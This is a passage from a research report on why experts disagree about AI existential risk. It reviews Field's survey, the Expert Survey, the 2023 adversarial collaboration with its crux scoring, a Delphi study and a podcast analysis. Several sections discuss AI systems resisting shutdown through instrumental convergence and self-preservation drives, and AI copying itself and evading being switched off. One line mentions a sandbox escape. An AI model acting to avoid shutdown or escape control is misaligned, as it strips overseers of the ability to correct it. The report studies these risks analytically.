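*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looks for beliefs that explain why experts' estimates of catastrophic risk, informally called P(doom), differ. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS plus about 100 PhD students, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from ERA:AI, the Cambridge fellowship that also funded it. All participants had either taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in the field for at least a year.

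Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on common objections from 42 interviews that Vael Gates had held with AI experts. The answers fell into two clusters. People who thought that catastrophic risks are overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" view. Respondents in the opposite cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

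The clusters are looser than their names suggest. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. At least 20% of respondents also agreed with a statement from each cluster, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that these risks are overstated. Someone could consistently hold both views by thinking that the danger is real but smaller than the headlines claim.

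The table gives the average ratings of three professional groups. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
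| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups are very small. There were probably seven safety researchers, since each of their averages is a whole number divided by seven (1.57 is 11/7). The industry averages similarly fit a group of 14. Even so, the 1.7-point gap between safety researchers and academics on the first statement is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.3-point gap between academics and industry is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

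The large gap in the survey is unsurprising, because someone who thinks that catastrophic risks are overstated is unlikely to apply for a fellowship to work on them. Some of the seven may have become worried through the work, but Field surveyed them only once, so their answers don't show whether the worry or the work came first.

The three groups gave almost the same answer about self-preservation drives, although this is a central premise of the argument for catastrophe. They disagreed much more about whether people could switch off a misbehaving system and whether AGI is close enough to matter. Safety researchers were the only group that leaned towards thinking existing methods can produce AGI. Comparing researchers by job therefore doesn't separate the effect of their training from that of their beliefs about timelines, which could account for some of the gap in concern.

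### Knowing the term "instrumental convergence"

Field's own explanation is that researchers differ in what they know. Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. For example, an AI trying to cure a disease and an AI trying to win at chess will both do better if they have more computing power and nobody shuts them down. If the idea is right, an AI could resist being switched off even if no developer gave it a wish to survive.

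Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises. But familiarity with the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (the square of −0.23), and some of the rest is noise in answers given on a five-point scale. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.05 and −0.40, and even a correlation of −0.40 would account for only 16%.

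Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but the paper's table shows that at least 37% had, because that many knew at least a little about it. The other 63% had either never heard of the concept or only heard of it. The 21% are the people who said they knew the concept well or knew a fair amount about it. The error makes machine learning researchers look less familiar with the subject than they are.

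About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, though most were unfamiliar with the name for the argument. The question about familiarity therefore probably measures contact with people who use the term as much as understanding of the idea.

The contrast is starker for familiarity with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AIs more capable than themselves. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% (probably 4 of 26) agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. The 26 presumably include all seven safety researchers, whose average answer of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed. Without them, the figure is 4 of 19, or 21%, and the gap shrinks from 26 points to 20. The safety researchers therefore account for only part of the gap, but 19 people are too few to say much about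 the rest.

Reading the literature could make people worried, or people who are already worried could be more likely to seek it out. Someone with friends in the AI safety community could also pick up both the vocabulary and the worry without reading much. Field had respondents read a short passage on AI, which barely changed their answers. This is weak evidence against the idea that a quick introduction would persuade skeptics, but a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a poor test of what years of reading would do.

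One of Field's results does support Jordan. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. Field connects this to the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from problems in present systems, and a philosophy approach, which reasons about the limit of very advanced ones. This distinction is similar to Jordan's. But Field surveyed only people with machine learning training or experience, and they still disagreed widely. If training matters within this sample, it must be through habits of thought that differ between people with similar qualifications.

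### Subgroups of the Expert Survey

The 2023 wave of the Expert Survey was 25 times as large as Field's survey, and its results fit the knowledge explanation poorly. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% among those who had thought about them a lot or a great deal. According to AI Impacts, the lowest option for amount of thought was worded "I can't remember thinking about this".

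Half of the people who had barely considered the subject gave 5% or more, but they should have clustered near zero if researchers were skeptical mainly because they did not know the arguments. The rise from 5% to 9% is consistent with Field's weak correlation and is ambiguous in the same way. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about a subject presumably improves people's predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are concerned.

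The paper contains a second, much larger estimate of this effect, which is probably wrong. In one table on the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, 71% of those who had thought a lot and 34% of those who had thought little gave such an outcome more than a 10% chance. The next table gives both groups a median of 5% on the same question, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The medians are easier to believe, because only 38% of all 2,704 respondents, about 1,030 people, gave 10% or more. If the first table were right, its two groups would account for about 1,000 of them, leaving almost none among the other 970 or so respondents.

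Respondents in universities and in industry both gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, and their medians for bad outcomes were also identical. Industry respondents gave slightly higher medians for good outcomes, with 12.75% for an "extremely good" result and 30% for one that was good on balance, compared with 10% and 25% in academia. They were therefore somewhat more hopeful but no less worried, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on financial interest. However, industry researchers were only 61% as likely as average to respond.

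Region of study made more difference. Respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe. They also expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. Concern about AI extinction could have influenced what respondents read or which job they took, but not where they took their first degree. Together, the two results seem to support the timelines explanation, but only weakly, because the Asian-educated group gave the same 5% as the others on the "extremely bad" question and a higher figure on "extremely good".

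Women generally gave lower probabilities to extreme outcomes, both good and bad. They made up about one in ten of the researchers and responded at 66% of the average rate, so a more balanced sample would hardly change the overall figures.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in the journal version of the paper that seniority had little effect on answers about extremely bad outcomes. Years in the field and number of citations had no significant effect on timelines either. If experience in machine learning gradually led people to see the extinction argument as naive, or as sound, the most experienced researchers should answer differently from newcomers. That difference could still be hidden if researchers who change their minds tend to leave the field.

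Grace and colleagues also compared respondents from NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences in the earlier waves, with the full 2023 sample. The two groups had very similar opinions in every comparison they made. The expansion to six venues is therefore less likely to explain why the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell between 2022 and 2023.

Field suspects that people who aren't worried don't know the safety literature, but many researchers think it is the worried who misunderstand the research. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. The Expert Survey gives neither explanation much support, at least among researchers themselves, because people who had thought about the subject a lot and people who had thought about it a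 little gave similar answers.

### Specialists in other fields

Comparing professions comes closer to testing the effect of training. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked four groups to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimates, as listed by Grace and colleagues, were 0.38% among superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risk, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general.

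The AI experts and the nuclear and biological specialists gave similar estimates, and the uncertainty ranges around their medians overlap heavily. Knowing how AI works seems to have made little difference compared with knowing about other catastrophes. The specialists as a whole differed more from the superforecasters. This could be because forecasters are trained to start from how often similar events have happened, and human extinction never has. It could equally well be because people tend to specialize in dangers they take seriously. The groups were also small, with only 15 general existential-risk experts, and the AI experts were only part of a group of 59.

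### Frontier labs and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, compared researchers from different workplaces through long interviews. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews covered whether AI will take over AI research and whether this would set off an intelligence explosion.

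Most of the frontier-lab researchers thought that the path to automating AI research was clear and that incremental improvements would be enough. The academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change how a field works, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one lab researcher expected the change to be gradual.

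This disagreement is about a premise, not the probability of catastrophe. The interviewees agreed more about the danger itself. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

The interviewees offered several reasons for the divide. One researcher who had left a frontier lab stressed first-hand experience, saying that people inside the labs remember what the systems could do two and four years earlier and which objections turned out to be false. Others described stigma in academia. One PhD student said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a lab researcher said that academics worry about their funding. Some lab staff said that "deep believers" often leave universities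 to join the labs. Skeptics replied that the labs have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors.

If first-hand experience explains the difference, people's views should change after they join a lab. If the difference arises because believers choose to join labs, their views should already differ before they join. Stigma would affect what academics say aloud more than what they think, so its effect might largely disappear in an anonymous survey. The Expert Survey is anonymous, and it found the same median risk in universities and in industry. That fits stigma, but it would also fit a difference in views about explosive growth that didn't affect estimates of catastrophe.

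The four people who had left frontier labs had inside experience but no longer worked there, and their views on the path to automation were mixed. If experience alone explained the lab view, most of them should still hold it. Four people are too few to settle this, particularly since their doubts may be why they left.

Disciplinary training does not explain this divide well, because the two groups work in the same field and the labs recruit from the universities. Colleagues seem more relevant, since most participants said that theirs thought much as they did. In the 2023 Expert Survey, only 10% of the respondents who were asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, although forecasts varied widely. Researchers surrounded by people who agree with them may not notice how unusual their shared view is.

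The interviews are better evidence of possible reasons for the divide than of its size, because Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random. They recruited partly from people who had published on self-improving AI, found ten of the 25 participants through contacts and recommendations, and deliberately looked for contrarians. Field alone developed the categories for analyzing the transcripts, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts.

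The interviews and the Expert Survey also differ on Asia. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people on the Chinese social network Weibo do not think an intelligence explosion is possible, and that Chinese companies just want to make money from applications. In the Expert Survey, respondents educated in Asia expected machine intelligence sooner than others did. Both could be true, because the survey's category covers a whole continent and includes people who now work elsewhere, while the professor was describing the general mood in one country.

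### Leaders of the AI safety community

The most worried group in these comparisons also knows the arguments best. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders and thinkers on AI safety and existential risk surveyed the people due to attend, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The question covered every cause, not just AI, so a few percentage points may reflect the risk of nuclear war or pandemics. The median AI researcher in the December 2024 Expert Survey gave a 10% chance for AI alone, with no deadline.

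The organisers acknowledge that they chose guests partly for already taking these risks seriously, and one attendee complained that the group mostly shared one outlook. Selection of this kind can be very strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk had a median estimate in the 40–60% range before the event began. Those people had only chosen to attend, and they were more worried than the summit's professionals.

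Selection does not easily explain how much the leaders disagreed. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24 points, compared with 23 points among the AI researchers who answered the Expert Survey's general question in 2023. Nearly everyone at the summit must have known what instrumental convergence is, yet their estimates varied about as much as those of the surveyed researchers, many of whom had hardly thought about the subject. The only visible difference in spread is that no leader answered below 5%. Either reading the literature leads people to reject very low estimates, or people with very low estimates do not get invited.

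Timelines also explained little of the disagreement. The leaders' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, with AGI defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Leaders with shorter timelines gave higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines explained about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Most of the leaders expected AGI within a few years of one another, so the correlation may understate the effect of timelines. Timelines could still help explain why the leaders as a group are more worried than other researchers.

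Selection also affects the other group in the comparison. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)*, a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Someone who thought at 20 that AI was likely to kill everyone might never have become a machine learning researcher, or might have become a safety researcher. The gap between 10% and 25% would then partly reflect career choices made before people had read much of the literature. Testing this would require estimates they gave before making those choices.

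## Structured debates between experts who disagree

In a structured debate about catastrophic risk, unlike in a survey, experts have to reply to people who disagree with them, and the organisers record their estimates before and after. This makes it possible to test whether researchers disagree because of differing timelines or on the merits. If they disagree on the merits, careful discussion should at least show which questions divide them, and might bring them closer together.

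### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, the nonprofit behind the monthly expert panel, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Karger and colleagues collected their extinction estimates from specialists and superforecasters in this tournament. Participants also had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. The two groups often agreed about the near future, though. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035.

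Some people doubted that the tournament tested the arguments properly. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss it alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he was unprepared to argue with people who thought AI was mostly hype, because he had half forgotten that smart people could think so.

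### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, before these complaints appeared in July, the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study that bears on them. *Risk Analysis* published a journal version in 2025. Rosenberg and his coauthors chose 22 people who disagreed strongly. The 11 skeptics had all put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had impressed the team or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The team expected the 11 "concerned" participants to put the chance above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The team began its search for them with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

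The work lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with an opponent, where they had to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. They also argued on a private forum, where the moderators stepped in a few times when the exchanges became combative.

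The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion. That is narrower than this report's definition of catastrophic risk, which also covers an AI taking permanent control and leaving billions of people alive.

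| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error. The debate itself seems to have had little to do with the drop in the concerned group's estimates. Three of the six said they were reacting to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI since the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a shift in public opinion that culminated in "a public statement by most of the leading figures", presumably the Center for AI Safety's. In this case, outreach lowered a worried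 person's estimate by making a good response look more likely, not by persuading them that AI was less dangerous or by provoking a backlash.

Another of the six moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that humanity survives. But the dispute goes beyond whether a few people would survive. The median probabilities of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period were 32% and 1%.

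### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues examined four hypotheses, one of which was that people disagree about AI risk because they have not engaged with the other side or do not understand it. The team found moderate evidence against this. In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments for each side, and the lists from a side's opponents largely matched those from its proponents. Most participants also said they were satisfied with the other group, although three of the concerned participants and one skeptic were dissatisfied.

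The lists did differ in one way. The skeptics' main argument was that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time. One concerned participant argued, conversely, that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right. The skeptics left this out of their account of the concerned group's arguments, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

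The choice between these two framings can decide the estimate. Suppose there are five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If extinction requires all five to fail, its probability is about 3%, but if survival requires all five to succeed, the probability of extinction is about 97%. Two people could agree about every step and still reach estimates near opposite extremes because they disagree about which outcome will happen unless something prevents it.

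The last, closely related hypothesis is that the groups hold different worldviews. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

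Another reader of the summary argued that this difference may come from the positions themselves. Anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why the future will be different, usually with theory, while someone who predicts continuity can point to the record. If so, the concerned participants did not bring a preference for theory to the debate, and they might reason just like the skeptics about any other subject. The study covered only AI, so it cannot settle this.

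### How the study scored a crux

The participants and the team came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about things that would be known by 2030. The team turned the best into 33 forecasting questions that participants spent about ten minutes each on, and four that they studied for about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of existential catastrophe if it was. The team then calculated what their estimate of catastrophe would have to be if the answer was no.

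A useful crux is a question whose answer is uncertain and would change someone's estimate of the risk. The report gives the example of Alice, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. Her risk estimate would be 28% if AI gained that ability by then and 15.7% if it did not. This would be one of the better cruxes for someone in the concerned group, but she would stay well inside that group either way.

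The team measured this with a score called value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. A second score, value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people expect their estimates to be once they know the answer. For example, suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Whether this growth happens would be a nearly perfect crux, because their whole disagreement is about that one event and would be resolved by 2030.

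No real question came close to this. The strongest was whether METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could do three things: plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

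The report works through the score for a pair in the middle of the ranking, a skeptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that METR finds the three abilities | 15.0% | 31.5% |
| Catastrophe estimate if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Catastrophe estimate if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

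They start 22.7 points apart. If METR finds the abilities, they will be about 30.3 points apart, and otherwise about 19.2. To weight these two outcomes, the team needs a single probability that METR will find the abilities, so it combines the pair's answers by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's odds are 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 and Yael's are 0.315/0.685 = 0.460. The geometric mean is √(0.176 × 0.460) = 0.285, which is a probability of 0.285/1.285 = 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

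0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

Learning the answer would therefore be expected to narrow the gap of almost 23 points by about one point. The report gives a slightly larger figure, 1.22 points, or 5.35% of the disagreement. It calculates that percentage on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes among very small probabilities, and then seems to apply it to the 22.7-point gap.

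Surprisingly, Blake and Yael converge only if METR finds no dangerous abilities, because Yael would then be less worried. If METR does find them, Yael becomes more worried and Blake hardly moves, so they end up further apart. The same is broadly true of the two groups. The median skeptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding, but puts the chance of such a finding at only 1%.

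The expected narrowing also occurs only because the pair disagree about what METR will find. Using Yael's 31.5% instead of the compromise figure leaves the expected gap at 22.7 points, since she cannot consistently expect her own estimate to fall on average. Using Blake's 15% reduces it to 20.9. The score therefore measures how much of a disagreement about 2100 comes from a disagreement about 2030, which for this pair is very little.

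### Short-term forecasts

The second hypothesis was that the groups expected different things in the near term, and on many questions they did. The median concerned participant thought it 80% likely that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, while the median skeptic thought it 10% likely. They gave estimates of 65% and 14%, respectively, that several published studies would show AI models pursuing instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. But learning the answer to either question would not have changed the median participant's estimate of catastrophe in either group.

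Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that any one of their near-term questions could explain at most about 5–10% of the disagreement. They did not ask how people's views would change if several surprising events happened together, which could matter more. The skeptics' low starting estimates also limit how likely they can consider a large increase. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%, because that alone would imply a current estimate above 0.1%.

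### Long-run expectations and timelines

The third hypothesis, that the groups expect different things in the long run, had the most support. The results for it are also the most direct evidence on timelines. The study defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

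If only powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, we can divide each group's final risk estimate by its estimated chance of powerful AI. The risk given powerful AI is then about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group, so this adjustment does not narrow the gap. This is a rough calculation with group medians, and the 2100 deadline can hide large differences in when people expect powerful AI. Someone who expects it in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2085 could both put the chance by 2100 at 90%, but the first expects five more decades in which it could cause a catastrophe.

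Another question comes closer to holding timelines fixed. The team asked how likely "transformative" growth was, meaning a year before 2070 in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%. Assuming such growth would happen, the groups put the chance of catastrophe at 26% and 0.5%. The skeptics' estimate was five times their original one, but the gap between the groups did not shrink in percentage points.

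Even this does not isolate the effect of timelines. One concerned participant said a year of explosive growth would be reassuring, because it would mean humanity had built an AI at least as capable as people and had so far survived it. Other forecasters took explosive growth as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Members of each group disagreed among themselves about whether it should raise or lower their risk estimates, so the question moved the average pair further apart.

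The groups disagreed far more about when AI would become the main force that determines the future, meaning that it would dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other animals in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045. The skeptics' median was 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Some participants did not think this would necessarily be bad. But the question is close to asking about a loss of human control, so using the answers to explain estimates of catastrophe would be nearly circular.

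The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting a long delay between powerful AI and AI dominance. A "long tail" of important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Physical skills may take longer to develop than cognitive ones, and an AI would need them to gain control of resources. The skeptics also saw a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

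The team also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, or a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The medians were:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The columns do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.)

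The authors take this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less over longer periods. However, the bottom row of this table covers milder outcomes than the main question as well as a longer period. For existential catastrophe before 2100, the concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the skeptics'. Counting milder outcomes reduces the ratio to less than five, and also extending the period reduces it further, to 1.3. In percentage points, counting milder outcomes widens the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period narrows it, to 10. The skeptics mostly expect later and milder trouble, so their skepticism is partly about timelines and partly about how much harm AI could do.

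Timelines seem to matter more in a written exchange from 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI automating AI research within a few years and becoming superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In a joint article later that year, the two teams agreed that AI will be a normal technology until there is a very strong form of AGI, that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future, and that alignment is unsolved. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether such an AGI will arrive soon. But two people could agree that a system would be abnormal and still disagree about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

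### Arguments on a podcast

Most researchers will never join an eight-week moderated debate, but many have explained their views at length in public. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze the arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises and sorted the premises by type: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. Of the 9,182 pairs, 82% had incompatible conclusions.

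For each of these pairs, Koçak and colleagues used the models to look for root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. They compared each type's share of the root disagreements with how often it came up in the arguments.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
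| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

One example is the disagreement between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AIs could make a disaster recoverable, and whether countermeasures, which have caught up with new threats in the past, can do so when there is no second chance. Four of their other disagreements follow from the one about gradual improvement.

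This supports the explanation that people disagree on the merits, including about timelines. The optimists' most common argument, made by ten speakers, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. The pessimists' most common argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for humans. That argument doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives.

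As the paper acknowledges, its method has a serious limitation for explaining the split, because it analyzes the reasons people state, which may not be the reasons they hold their views. An executive influenced by money and a researcher annoyed by campaigners would both argue about causes and forecasts on a podcast, because listeners take those arguments seriously. Podcast guests are also a prominent and talkative minority of the field. Two reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments against the transcripts and had no reservations about 196, but this tested whether the models summarized people correctly, not whether they found the real root of a disagreement.

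Across all the AI topics on the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. This comparison is relevant to the complaint that the case for risk depends on long chains of reasoning. The difference is statistically reliable, but too small to suggest that worried people argue differently.

### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Face-to-face debate can make people defensive, especially if they care about their status. The Delphi method is designed to avoid this. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds.

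The experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 risks over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than the collaboration's. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was 21.5% if companies and governments carried on as they were, and about 12% if they took cost-effective precautions.

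If people disagreed mainly because they had not heard each other's reasons, their answers should have converged between rounds. The paper's main text does not show whether they did, because it gives the final results without comparing the rounds. Respondents also began each later round with their earlier answers filled in, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

In their final answers, the experts broadly agreed that the typical harm would be moderate, but Saeri and colleagues report that they still "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime, as we would expect if they were estimating without past cases to guide them. Saeri and colleagues suggest that an adversarial collaboration might resolve what the Delphi method could not, though the 2023 attempt gives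 little reason for optimism.

We can learn little from the panel about skeptics among machine learning researchers. Panelists needed experience or publications related to AI risk, governance or safety, and some nominated themselves. Panelists also rated only the risks they said they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most.

### Why so few people moved

The 2023 collaboration does not establish that the disagreement is genuine. Informed people argued for weeks without changing their views, but people whose views had become part of their identity would have done the same. They could have learned to summarize their opponents' views well without seriously considering changing their minds.

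Some of the results look like entrenchment, because each group's most informative near-term question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates by 2030. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question said it would make no difference to them. The skeptics found it more informative to know whether the superforecasters would become more worried.

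This could be loyalty, but it could also be sensible, because people have reason to learn from those whose judgment they trust. One skeptic said that if the alignment researchers' arguments did not convince him now, he was not sure that a change in their views should. Rosenberg and colleagues think this kind of learning is the likelier explanation, but they did not test it. Koçak and colleagues cite the collaboration as showing that causal models and forecasts drive the disagreement, but it did not show that much, since Rosenberg and colleagues leave room for motives unrelated to evidence.

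Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the two sides had unequal stakes. If AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising a risk estimate from 0.1% to 2%. On this view, the concerned group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records should count heavily against its argument. The reader has a point about motives, but forecasting records are weaker evidence here than they may seem, because most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within about two years and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

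The skeptics were also mostly generalist forecasters rather than machine learning researchers. They had no AI careers to protect and probably no attachment to open weights, and campaigners had not told them that their work might kill everyone. Most still thought the risk was tiny, which shows that people can reach that view without the motives that the social explanations attribute to researchers. Skeptical machine learning researchers may still have been influenced by those motives, and a debate between Ng and Bengio might depend on resentments that this group did not have.

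The team deliberately recruited only people whose estimates were below 1% or were expected to be above 10%. Many researchers fall between the two, and they may be easier to persuade. There was also no comparison group that skipped the debate, so there is no way to separate the effect of eight weeks of argument from the effect of the news that spring.

The study offers a way to test for entrenchment, because participants said in advance how they would react to particular events. The median skeptic said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face doesn't settle whether AI can do this, since escaping from a sandbox doesn't demonstrate all three abilities. If evaluators do find them by 2030, the institute can ask the same skeptics again. Skeptics who raise their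 estimates as they said they would were probably responding to evidence all along, while any who stay at 0.1% would have to explain why the finding no longer counts.

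## Experiments that put risk arguments to people

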